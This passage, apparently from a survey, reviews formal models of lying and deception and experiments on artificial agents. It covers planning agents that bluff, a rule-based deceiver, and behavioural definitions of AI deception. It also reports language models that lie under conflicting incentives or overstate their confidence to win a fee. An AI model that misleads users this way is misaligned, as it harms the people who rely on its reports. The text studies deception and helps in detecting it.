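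Neither baseline captures what seems wrong with the predatory firefly's flash. Suppose predators and mates always flash. If a predator stayed dark, the male would conclude that nothing was there, so he assigns a higher probability to the truth, that a predator is there, when it flashes than he would under its only alternative, staying dark. The flash is still damaging, because the male would not have approached if he had seen nothing. Fallis and Lewis later classed mimicry as deceptive by changing their account of what signals mean while keeping the same baseline.

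### Separate prices for lying and deception

The law often treats false statements and misleading ones differently. American regulators can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, while courts usually base damages on the losses it caused. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), Jeremy Bertomeu and Edwige Cheynel model a sender who faces separate penalties for making false statements and for misleading. Earlier models, such as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, included a penalty only for lying.

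A manager has a signal s about a firm's value θ and issues a report r. Accounting rules don't fit every firm, so the truthful report under the rules is s + x, where x is *language noise* that the manager can see and investors can't. Investors value the firm at P(r), their expectation of θ given the report. The manager's utility is

u = P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])².

The first term is the benefit of a high valuation. The second is the lying cost, which grows with the distance between the report and what the rules prescribe. The third is the deception cost, which grows with the distance between what investors believe and what the manager believes. A report can be untruthful without being deceptive, for instance if the rules make a healthy firm look weak and the manager corrects for it. This standard for deception is stricter than Sobel's, since the deception cost applies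 to any gap between the two beliefs, even if no available report would have closed it.

Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which the report is a linear function of s and x, and the valuation is a linear function of the report:

P(r) = β₀ + β₁r.

The slope β₁, the *belief sensitivity*, is how much the valuation rises when the report rises by 1. Finding the manager's best report for a given slope, and then the slope that Bayes' rule implies for that report, gives

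eβ₁² + (cΔ − eλ)β₁ − c = 0.

λ is the weight that the manager's own signal deserves as evidence about θ, and equals 1 if the manager knows the value exactly. Δ is the variance of a truthful report divided by the variance of θ. For any positive c, this equation has exactly one positive solution.

When λ = 1 and Δ = 2, the manager knows the value, and the language noise has the same variance as the value. With both variances equal to 1, a noise mean of zero and a lying cost of c = 1, the equation becomes eβ₁² + (2 − e)β₁ − 1 = 0.

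| Deception cost e | Sensitivity β₁ | Weight on language noise | Investors' remaining variance | Average exaggeration | Manager's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.809 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

With no deception cost, the manager cares only about s + x and passes on all the noise. A deception cost gives the manager a reason to filter it out, so the report becomes more informative and investors respond to it more strongly. This makes exaggeration more rewarding. Raising the report by 1 adds β₁ to the valuation, while the extra lying cost is c times the existing exaggeration, so the manager exaggerates by β₁/c on average. Investors know this and subtract it, so the manager bears the lying cost without fooling them.

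### Cheaper lies and better information

Raising the lying cost has the opposite effects, so the manager exaggerates less but also follows the rules more closely, including their noise. The next table keeps e at 1 and varies c.

| Lying cost c | Sensitivity β₁ | Average exaggeration | Investors' remaining variance | Manager's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.26 |
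| 1 | 0.618 | 0.62 | 0.276 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 9.10 | 0.010 | 4.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 99.0 | 0.0001 | 49.0 |

As the lying cost approaches zero, the manager's exaggeration grows without limit, but investors still learn almost everything the manager knows. At exactly zero, the only linear equilibrium is uninformative, because the manager would always exaggerate by a little more than investors subtracted. Even a tiny lying cost stops the exaggeration from growing beyond the point where the cost of exaggerating further equals the gain.

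How much investors learn depends only on the ratio of e to c, so they can learn just as much at a lower cost to the manager. Setting e at 100 and c at 1 leaves the same remaining variance as the last row of the table, 0.0001, but costs the manager 0.99 instead of 49. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the best way to approach full revelation is to penalise deception heavily and tolerate some lying. With a third penalty that is higher for lies that mislead and lower for those that don't, the manager's expected cost can fall towards zero as well.

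These conclusions depend on what the enforcer and investors know. A deception penalty requires somebody to find out what the manager believed. If an enforcer sees only the report and what the rules prescribed, it can't separate misreporting from language noise, and the deception penalty no longer improves communication. In the example, β₁ would go back to 0.5 however large the penalty. The model also assumes that investors know how much the manager wants a high valuation. If they don't, some of the variation in reports reflects the manager's motives, and raising the lying cost from a low level makes reports more informative by reducing that variation.

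The linear-Gaussian setting imposes further limits. It assumes that values and noise follow normal distributions, penalties are quadratic, and reports can be any number. An average exaggeration of 99 standard deviations is possible only because reports have no upper bound. On a bounded scale, the managers of the best firms could all end up sending the highest report, and investors could no longer tell those firms apart.

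The restriction to linear equilibria also affects the advice about penalties. With no lying cost, the manager and investors could communicate in rough categories, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and these would become finer as the deception cost rose. In the limit of full information, the manager's cost in the example would be 0.89, compared with 1 in the best linear equilibrium. Some lying cost is better for the manager than none only if the standard deviation of the firm's value is at least 1.13 times that of the language noise here. In a second linear equilibrium, investors read higher reports as worse news. The manager may prefer this equilibrium when the lying cost is low because it requires no enormous exaggeration, though it conveys little.

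All the investors in the model are strategic receivers with a correct model of the manager, so the mismatch term in the accuracy identity is zero. The deception cost therefore penalises the information that investors lack, not false beliefs that they hold on average. At a lying cost of 0.01, strategic investors learn almost everything from the reports, but the same reports would lead a literal investor to overvalue the firm by an average of 99 standard deviations.

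## Artificial agents that plan with a model of their audience, 2019 to 2026

In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the manager knows exactly how investors will respond to each report, because both sides are in equilibrium. A program that negotiates or gives advice has no such guarantee, so it must estimate how its audience will react. One way to build such a program is to have it choose messages as it chooses other actions, by predicting what the receiver will believe and do in response.

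### Messages as actions

*Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* (Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari, 2019) outlined a framework for agents that plan with a model of their audience, and *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) developed it in full. The framework extends the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each state, revises it after every observation, and picks actions for their long-run reward. In an *interactive* POMDP, the agent also keeps probabilities over models of the other agents, including what they believe and want. The *communicative* interactive POMDP adds messages, which agents send as actions and receive as observations.

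Suppose you are in a hotel in Palo Alto, expecting about 60°F, and your friend Joe says that it is 45°F outside. Joe's weather app might be showing Chicago, or Joe might be a prankster. In simplified form, the framework combines these considerations as follows:

P(state, sender | message) ∝ P(message | sender's beliefs and aims) × P(sender's beliefs | state) × P(state, sender's aims).

The first factor on the right measures the sender's sincerity, the second measures how well informed the sender is, and the third is the prior. The left side covers both the sender and the state, so a strange report can change your opinion of Joe as well as of the weather.

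To choose what to send, an agent gives each combination of a message and a physical action the value

immediate reward + γ × expected value of the beliefs that follow,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and discounts later rewards. A message moves nothing in the physical world, so apart from any cost of sending it, its value comes from what the other agent will do after hearing it. Joe might enjoy seeing you step outside in a winter coat, but if he plans far enough ahead, he will also count the cost of your never believing him again.

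The receiver assumes that the sender chooses messages by the same exponential rule as in the Rational Speech Act model, so that messages with higher values are more likely. It therefore expects the sender to be honest only to the extent that honesty benefits the sender.

Each agent has a level and models others only at lower levels, so the reasoning ends at the bottom level with an agent that takes messages literally. The computation needed for planning grows quickly. With ten candidate models of the other agent and three levels, an agent may have to solve 1,000 POMDPs. An agent also can't represent a partner more sophisticated than itself, which is a serious limitation if the partner is trying to deceive it.

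### Listening for a tiger

In Gmytrasiewicz's example, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a pot of gold behind the other. If both open the gold door, each gets 20. If both open the tiger's door, each loses 50, and if they open different doors, each loses 100. If both listen instead, each loses 2 per round and hears a growl, which comes from the correct side 60% of the time. Both know they have the same payoffs, so neither has a reason to lie.

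An agent that starts at 50–50 and hears a growl on the left gives the tiger a 0.60 probability of being there. Each further growl on the left multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The table is for an agent that hears only growls on the left and whose partner reports the same beliefs as the agent's.

| Step | Growls heard so far | Partner's report | Belief with messages | Belief without messages |
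|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

At step 5 the agent opens the right-hand door. Without messages, it would not have reached 0.94 until step 8, so the messages save three rounds of listening, worth 6 points to each agent. Each agent also learns from the messages what the other is likely to do, which reduces the risk that they open different doors.

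The agent has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The partner's report of 0.77 at step 4 rests on three growls, but the agent already knows about two of them: its own first growl, which it told the partner about, and the growl behind the partner's first report. An agent that treated all three as new would reach 0.94 at step 4, when the correct figure is 0.88. The Bayesian update avoids this mistake by tracking why the partner holds each belief.

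Gmytrasiewicz only sketches what happens if the partner might have other aims, but a small calculation illustrates this. Suppose that an agent has heard two growls on the left and thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner reports the opposite of what it heard. If the partner reports a probability of 0.60 that the tiger is on the left, the agent's own probability rises from 0.69 to 0.74, rather than to the 0.77 it would reach if it fully trusted its partner. Its suspicion falls from 20% to 18%, because the report agrees with its own evidence. A report favouring the right would have raised its suspicion to 23%. If the agent had started with 50% suspicion, the report would not have changed its belief about where the tiger is.

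This partner reverses its reports mechanically. A partner that planned its lies would also account for the agent's suspicion, a problem that Gmytrasiewicz left for later work.

### Bluffing and scepticism

In the fruit-buying simulations by Alon and colleagues, both sides plan this way. An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor, and the buyer walks to one and eats it. The seller sees the choice and the distances, then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer must buy one. The buyer's payoff is the value of both fruits eaten, minus the steps walked and the price paid, and the seller's payoff is that price. The values of an apple and an orange to the buyer add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

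The simplest buyer ignores the seller and takes the apple first if its value exceeds its distance. A level-0 seller assumes it faces such a buyer and infers the buyer's tastes accordingly. A level-1 buyer predicts this inference and chooses the first fruit partly to influence prices. A level-2 seller expects a level-1 buyer, and a level-3 buyer expects a level-2 seller.

Suppose that everyone always picks the best option, that the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and that the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The simplest buyer takes the orange and gains 0.5. A level-0 seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges 9 for the next one. The buyer pays and gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

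A level-1 buyer eats the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller now infers only that the apple is worth at least 1. If all such values are equally likely, the best prices are 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. The buyer gets the orange for 4.75 and ends up with 4.25.

Every level-1 buyer takes the apple at these distances, whatever its tastes. A level-2 seller knows this, so it learns nothing from the choice and charges 5 for each fruit. The table gives averages over all possible tastes, with the distances unchanged.

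| Buyer and seller | Information in first choice (bits) | Buyer's average payoff | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest buyer, level-0 seller | 0.469 | 6.18 | 5.41 |
| Level-1 buyer, level-0 seller | 0 | 6.51 | 4.99 |
| Level-1 buyer, level-2 seller | 0 | 6.50 | 5.00 |

The bluff lowers the seller's average payoff by 0.42, and scepticism recovers only about 0.01 of that. In terms of the accuracy identity, a sceptical receiver can remove the mismatch but can't restore information that the sender no longer provides. The bluff also lowers the buyer and seller's combined payoff by 0.10, because some buyers eat a fruit they hardly like.

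Alon and colleagues' simulated buyers choose less consistently, but the pattern is similar. Level-1 buyers reveal much less about their tastes, especially when one fruit is close. With the apple 7 steps away, a level-1 buyer doesn't favour it until its value reaches about 7.5, so the seller underestimates how much the buyer likes apples. Level-2 sellers largely ignore a choice of the nearer fruit but treat a choice of the farther one as strong evidence of a real preference. Level-3 buyers therefore have few new ways to mislead the seller, and they behave much like level-1 buyers. Alon and colleagues conclude that, in settings like this one, each extra level of reasoning adds less than the one before.

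The payoffs don't directly reward deception or scepticism. They depend only on fruit, walking and money, whereas earlier researchers had produced secretive agents by rewarding them directly for revealing little. The bluff also requires a conflict of interest, not just a model of the other agent's mind. The agents in the Tiger game model each other just as deliberately, but they tell the truth.

Scepticism can also be misplaced. A level-2 seller always assumes the buyer is level-1, even if the buyer is actually naive. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes related simulations in which overly cautious agents mistake an honest partner's behaviour for trickery and do worse as a result.

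### Donald and Ivan

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a deceiver that reasons with logical rules instead of planning over probabilities. Their deceiver, Donald, has a list of what his target, Ivan, believes and can infer. When Ivan asks a question, Donald simulates giving each possible answer and works out what Ivan would conclude.

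Suppose Donald sells ferry tickets and Ivan asks him whether the bridge is closed. Donald knows it is open. He also knows Ivan would take a closed bridge to mean the ferry was the only way across. Saying "It's closed" would therefore lead Ivan to the conclusion Donald wants.

In an example from Sarkadi and colleagues, Donald estimates his chance of successfully lying to Ivan by multiplying Ivan's trust in him (0.4), his own skill at reading that trust (0.8) and his confidence in his model of Ivan (0.8). The result is about 0.26. A cautious Donald lies only if the estimate is at least 0.75, so he truthfully says that the bridge is open. But Ivan is sceptical and believes the opposite of what he is told unless his trust is at least 0.75. He therefore decides that the bridge is closed and buys a ticket.

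Sarkadi and colleagues call this *unintended deception*. A reckless Donald, who requires only 0.25, would have lied, and Ivan would have correctly concluded that the bridge was open.

The result depends on a crude rule for distrust. If trust is the probability that an answer to a yes-or-no question is correct, and Ivan has no other evidence, trust of 0.6 should leave him 60% sure that the answer is true. The sceptical Ivan would instead adopt the less likely answer. Also, because the estimate is the product of trust, skill and confidence, it can't exceed 0.64 when skill and confidence are each 0.8, so a cautious Donald would never try to deceive even a completely trusting Ivan.

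In this model, greater trust makes Donald more willing to lie. By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that a customer's initial trust hardly changed how often language models playing opposite the customer lied. But among the 11 models that lied fairly often without being told to, the success rate of those lies rose from about 18% at low trust to 58% at high trust.

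Sarkadi and colleagues count an outcome as deception only if Donald has a model of Ivan's mind and intends him to hold the false belief. A lie doesn't require such a model, according to a summary of this work in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020). Donald's intention is easy to establish because the programmers wrote it into a list of his desires, but most artificial agents have no such list.

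### A definition based on behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues defined deception by artificial agents in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate and apply that definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The definition uses a *structural causal game*, a diagram in which arrows show how chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs affect one another.

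In such a game, a sender deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. The sender intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe it.

Belief and intention are both defined here in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. A sender intends an outcome if some other policy would serve the sender equally well were that outcome guaranteed.

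In Sahbane and colleagues' war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

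| Signaller's policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending is the signaller's best policy against a target that attacks only when it sees a retreat. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would be better than always defending (3.0 against 2.9), so the signaller defends in order to prevent an attack. When the signaller is weak, the target acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't believe this, because it would defend whatever it saw, so all three conditions hold.

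The target's probability of facing a strong opponent is 0.9 both before and after it sees the signaller defend, so the signal is not misleading by any measure that compares beliefs with the prior. The signal still counts as deceptive under the definition, because the definition treats belief as all or nothing and infers it from the target's decision. Suppose the target could also send a scout, and this was its best move when it was 90% sure. It would no longer act as though it had seen a strong opponent, so under the definition it would have no false belief and would not be deceived, even if the signaller's behaviour and the target's probabilities stayed the same.

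The test for the sender's belief is also crude. The weak signaller doesn't count as believing it is weak either, even though it has just observed this, because it always defends.

The definition can apply to an agent that makes no statement, such as the level-1 buyer who eats an unwanted apple. If the later prices were fixed at 5.25 and 4.75, this buyer would get 5.25 by taking the orange first and 4.25 by taking the apple, so it takes the apple to influence the prices. The level-0 seller acts as though it had seen that the apple was worth at least 1 to the buyer, which is false. The level-2 seller is uninformed but doesn't hold this false belief.

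Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train honest agents. One method removes the sender's influence on the target's decision during training. It produced an honest signaller in the war game but failed in a second game, where the sender could earn something only by telling the target a number, because without influence on the target the sender had nothing to learn from. Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent that can't influence people can't teach or coordinate with them. Their alternative, *shielding*, tests each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe one if the new one fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and it checks every possible situation, which is practical only in games this small.

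### Reading intention from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) examine intention in more detail in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

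Sometimes no single outcome is reason enough to act. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but wouldn't give for any one of these alone. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make not giving just as good. That set includes all three outcomes but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

An outside observer usually can't see an agent's payoffs or beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a test based only on behaviour, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with the definition based on the agent's beliefs and payoffs if the agent chooses the best policy under every such guarantee and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

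Researchers applied the test to two programs trained to play *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. The first had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. The second had trained on levels with the coin in many places. It stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

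They also tested GPT-4, a language model since superseded, by telling it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. By the behavioural test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a naive application of the test implies that it translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

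Ward and colleagues say that an observer can infer intention this way only if they share the agent's causal picture and can make enough changes. In this case, it could help to run a further test in which the user mentions C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused again, the user's knowledge was probably not what mattered.

The test may also be too broad. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so by this standard it seems to intend the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very wide range of systems, but reply that ascribing intentions to a system is more appropriate the better it fits a model of a rational agent. They argue that GPT-4 fits approximately, since it adapts to many tasks and to changes in its prompt. The C-4 case suggests that GPT-4 fit the model only loosely.

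Nobody can test every combination of outcomes either, but a single test can still rule something out. If guaranteeing the coin changes nothing, getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own.

A more basic objection is that language models may not have intentions at all. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition of deception because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to these models. Ward and colleagues reply that a behavioural definition of intention makes the term precise without requiring access to a system's inner states. That answers the objection that the term is vague, but someone who thinks intention is a mental state will say Ward and colleagues have defined something else.

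### Leaving intention out

An earlier paper by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), instead defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. Roughly, a sender has this incentive if its best policy influences the target by affecting what it knows about some fact, and the target would act differently if it could see that fact.

In one of their examples, an AI system guarding a diamond earns its reward by reporting the diamond's position in coordinates too precise for its human overseer to understand, so the human can't tell whether the diamond is still in the vault. The 2022 definition classes this as an incentive to deceive, although the AI gains nothing from the human's confusion. The paper suggested that a notion of intention could separate such side effects from deliberate deception. The later definition does so, because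 Ward and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its payoff, and the human's decision in this example does not.

Other functional definitions replace intention with benefit, as Skyrms did for animal signals. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) requires a benefit to separate deception from error, and suggests measuring that benefit by the system's training objective, for example as a higher reward. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to believe something false and act in a way that benefits the system, whether or not the system has anything like a mental state.

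An observer must still decide what benefits a program. After training, a language model may receive no reward for anything it says. Its benefit then has to mean something like what its training would have rewarded, or what its operator earns.

### A mistake, a half-truth and a habit

The two approaches lead to different verdicts on several cases in which a shop's software assistant or Donald makes a sale. In the table, "intention" means Ward and colleagues' three conditions and "benefit" means the 2025 survey's test, read literally.

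| Case | Intention | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misinforms a customer by mistake and makes a sale | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Donald makes a true statement in order to mislead | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Donald makes the same statement for another reason, knowing that it will mislead | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| The assistant misleads out of habit and would do so even if the sale were certain | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
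| The assistant misleads but would stop if the sale were certain | Deceptive | Deceptive |

For the honest mistake, suppose that the manufacturer's web page wrongly lists a camera as waterproof, the assistant repeats this, and the customer buys it. The assistant would have answered differently if the listing had been different, so it believes what it says, and the third condition fails. The benefit test is still met, because it requires only a false belief and a profitable sale. Requiring a benefit excludes errors that gain nothing, but not errors that happen to bring a benefit. An earlier survey, *AI Deception* (2023), avoids this problem by requiring the system to cause false beliefs *systematically*, as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. Fallis and Lewis similarly repaired Skyrms's definition by requiring that the benefit explain the signal.

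For the half-truth, suppose that the bridge really is closed but there is also a tunnel. Donald says only that the bridge is closed, and Ivan wrongly concludes that the ferry is the only way across. Both definitions can still count this as deception, because neither requires the statement itself to be false. Sarkadi and colleagues likewise note that telling the truth can be deceptive. The definitions give different results if Donald's job is to announce closures and he would have said the same thing to someone who already had a ticket. Ivan's ticket purchase is then a side effect that Donald did not intend, even if he foresaw it. Many people would still blame Donald for not mentioning the tunnel, so a definition that requires intention may be too narrow for judging responsibility.

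The hardest case is an assistant that acts out of habit, such as one that tells every customer only two items are left without checking the stock. If it says this even to customers who have already paid, then by the behavioural test it doesn't intend to sell, just as the first *CoinRun* program wasn't after the coin. This seems too lenient if the assistant learned the phrase because it increased sales. One could also apply the test to training, and ask whether the assistant would have learned the phrase if every customer had been certain to buy. If not, the sales explain the habit, even though the finished program no longer responds to them. If the assistant copied the phrase from old advertisements, any increase in sales is a coincidence. The 2025 survey's test doesn't distinguish these two histories, but the 2023 survey's probably does.

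The assistant's reason for saying "only two left" helps predict what it will do if the shop bans the phrase. An assistant that repeats it out of habit will stop misleading customers about the stock, but one that says it to make a sale may find another way to mislead them. A regulator concerned only with customers' beliefs could ignore this difference, because customers are equally misled about the stock in every version.

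## Language models tested against the theory, 2025 and 2026

An assistant that tells every customer "only two left" may be following a habit or trying to make a sale, and researchers can't tell which from a single message. A formal game specifies what the sender knows and wants, so researchers can work out what a strategic sender would do and check whether a language model does it. A match is good evidence of strategy only if a model following some simpler rule would have behaved differently.

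### An adviser with a known bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the position of Crawford and Sobel's budget official. Each model received the state s, its own bias b and the payoff rule, and then sent one message. The receiver was a statistical program that estimated the state from the logged messages and states, so it could correct for patterns in a model's messages.

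In equilibrium the official names one of a few categories, and the categories get coarser as the bias grows. The table shows the share of uncertainty about the state that the messages remove, with states sorted into 20 equal ranges. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most categories in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
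|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models reveal less as the bias grows, but still 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. People in laboratory versions of the game also often reveal more than equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

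The models typically reported s + b and didn't use categories. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows this can subtract b and recover the state, so an exact report of s + b would lose no information at any bias. The decline in the last column must therefore come from messages that departed from this pattern.

A sender can reveal more information without being more truthful. If the accepted meaning of a number is the amount the project needs, nearly every report with a positive bias is a lie, but one that the receiver fully discounts, which Sobel calls puffery.

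The sender lost less by revealing the state than it would have by reporting only a category. When the receiver subtracts the bias, the sender's loss is b², or 0.0144 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.0496 with two categories. A sender that cared only about its payoff therefore had reason to reveal the state, just as an honest one did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague gave the sender a higher payoff.

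They also tested whether the models could find the equilibrium when told how many categories it had and that each covered an interval. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Using the hint usually made the sender worse off.

Naming the right interval might mean that a model had worked out the equilibrium, or only that it had seen the standard formula in its training data. To tell which, the researchers gave the models a false hint that stated two more categories than can exist at that bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5, which had done well with the correct hint, mostly answered with labels such as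 "Interval 9".

An error in the original scoring program nearly hid these results. The program read only the first number in each message, so it treated "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the boundaries of the seven-category equilibrium to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the program counted only two categories. The researchers found the error by checking the wording of the messages.

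### Letters, evidence and opinions

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor chooses among abstract signals. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had language models write the signals as ordinary prose. In one of its games, a professor writes letters about students, a third of whom are strong, and wants a company to hire them all. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. Out of 300 students, the professor can recommend the 100 strong ones and up to 100 weak ones before the company stops trusting the letters. At that limit, the company gains nothing on average from reading them. The paper's courtroom game has the same best plan as Kamenica and Gentzkow's original.

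The sender and receiver were both copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. A solver kept a list of writing instructions for each side, such as using a positive tone. It worked out how often each side should use each instruction, asked a language model for better instructions, and repeated the process. The receiver could see the main parts of the sender's instructions, which was meant to imitate commitment.

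After ten rounds, the potential gain from switching instructions had fallen to about 0.1. The senders described strong students and guilty defendants accurately, as the best plan requires, and lied about some of the others. Li and colleagues report that the results were consistent with those of standard solution methods. When the sender faced the same receiver repeatedly and the receiver could remember earlier rounds, the sender tended to be honest at first, then lied more, and settled on a low rate of lying after the receiver retaliated.

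These results show that a search can steer a model towards the optimum, but they leave open whether the model would find it alone. Removing the imitation of commitment also barely changed how often the senders lied. In theory the effect should be large, because a prosecutor who wants convictions but can't commit gets none. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender's reputation might replace commitment in repeated play. Even if they are right, the match with the theory is weak evidence that the models were following Kamenica and Gentzkow's reasoning.

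*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested persuasion on real debate topics. A sender tried to persuade a receiver, played by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, of a claim, and was scored on how far the receiver moved towards the claim from its initial position. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver further. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, raised the scores of a model with 3 billion parameters to a level comparable with those of much larger models. The gains carried over to other receivers.

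A gain of this kind may reflect a gullible receiver as much as a skilful sender. A Bayesian receiver's posteriors average to its prior, so the prosecutor profits only because the verdict changes abruptly at a probability of 0.5. If reading arguments raises a receiver's belief on average, the receiver has misjudged the sender. Cheng and You had 45 people check the receiver's reactions, which were generally reasonable in direction and size, but this is a weaker requirement than Bayes' rule.

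### A sender who earns a fee for being trusted

Unlike the budget official, a program that earns a fee whenever someone hires it benefits from the same decision in every state. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied such a program in *The Confidence Game*. In their model, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent that may fail. The agent observes whether the task is easy or hard for it, reports high or low confidence, and keeps the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how well it performs only when she hires it.

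Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, and an agent claimed high confidence but failed, she would attribute the failure to bad luck. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

How often a strategic agent should bluff depends on its reputation. If the user would trust it even after a failure, it should bluff on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, it should bluff on every hard task only when today's fee matters enough compared with tomorrow's. In the experiment, the threshold was a weight of 0.46 on today's fee, below which the agent should bluff only some of the time.

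The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge could not explain any misreporting. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, a high-confidence report raises the chance that the task is easy from 50% to only 64%. Each report carries about 0.22 bits of information about whether the task is easy, compared with 1 bit from an honest agent.

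The model still bluffed less than is optimal under the theory. It bluffed on 72% of the hard tasks where a strategic agent should always bluff. It forecast a 68% chance that a high report would get it hired, when the simulated user was certain to hire it. It also behaved as if one failure could ruin its reputation, when its reputation was secure. But when its forecasts implied a higher payoff for one report than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time, so most of the shortfall seems to come from misjudging the user.

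On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it. The difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 outside the game to 0.139 inside it. The incentive therefore made the model's confidence higher and less useful for spotting errors.

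Arghal and colleagues calculate that the behaviour in the main experiment would make a literal user lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. They split the loss in the same way as the accuracy identity. About 71% of it comes from information that the reports no longer contain, and the rest from the user's mistaken trust. A user who knew exactly how the agent reported could recover only the part due to mistaken trust.

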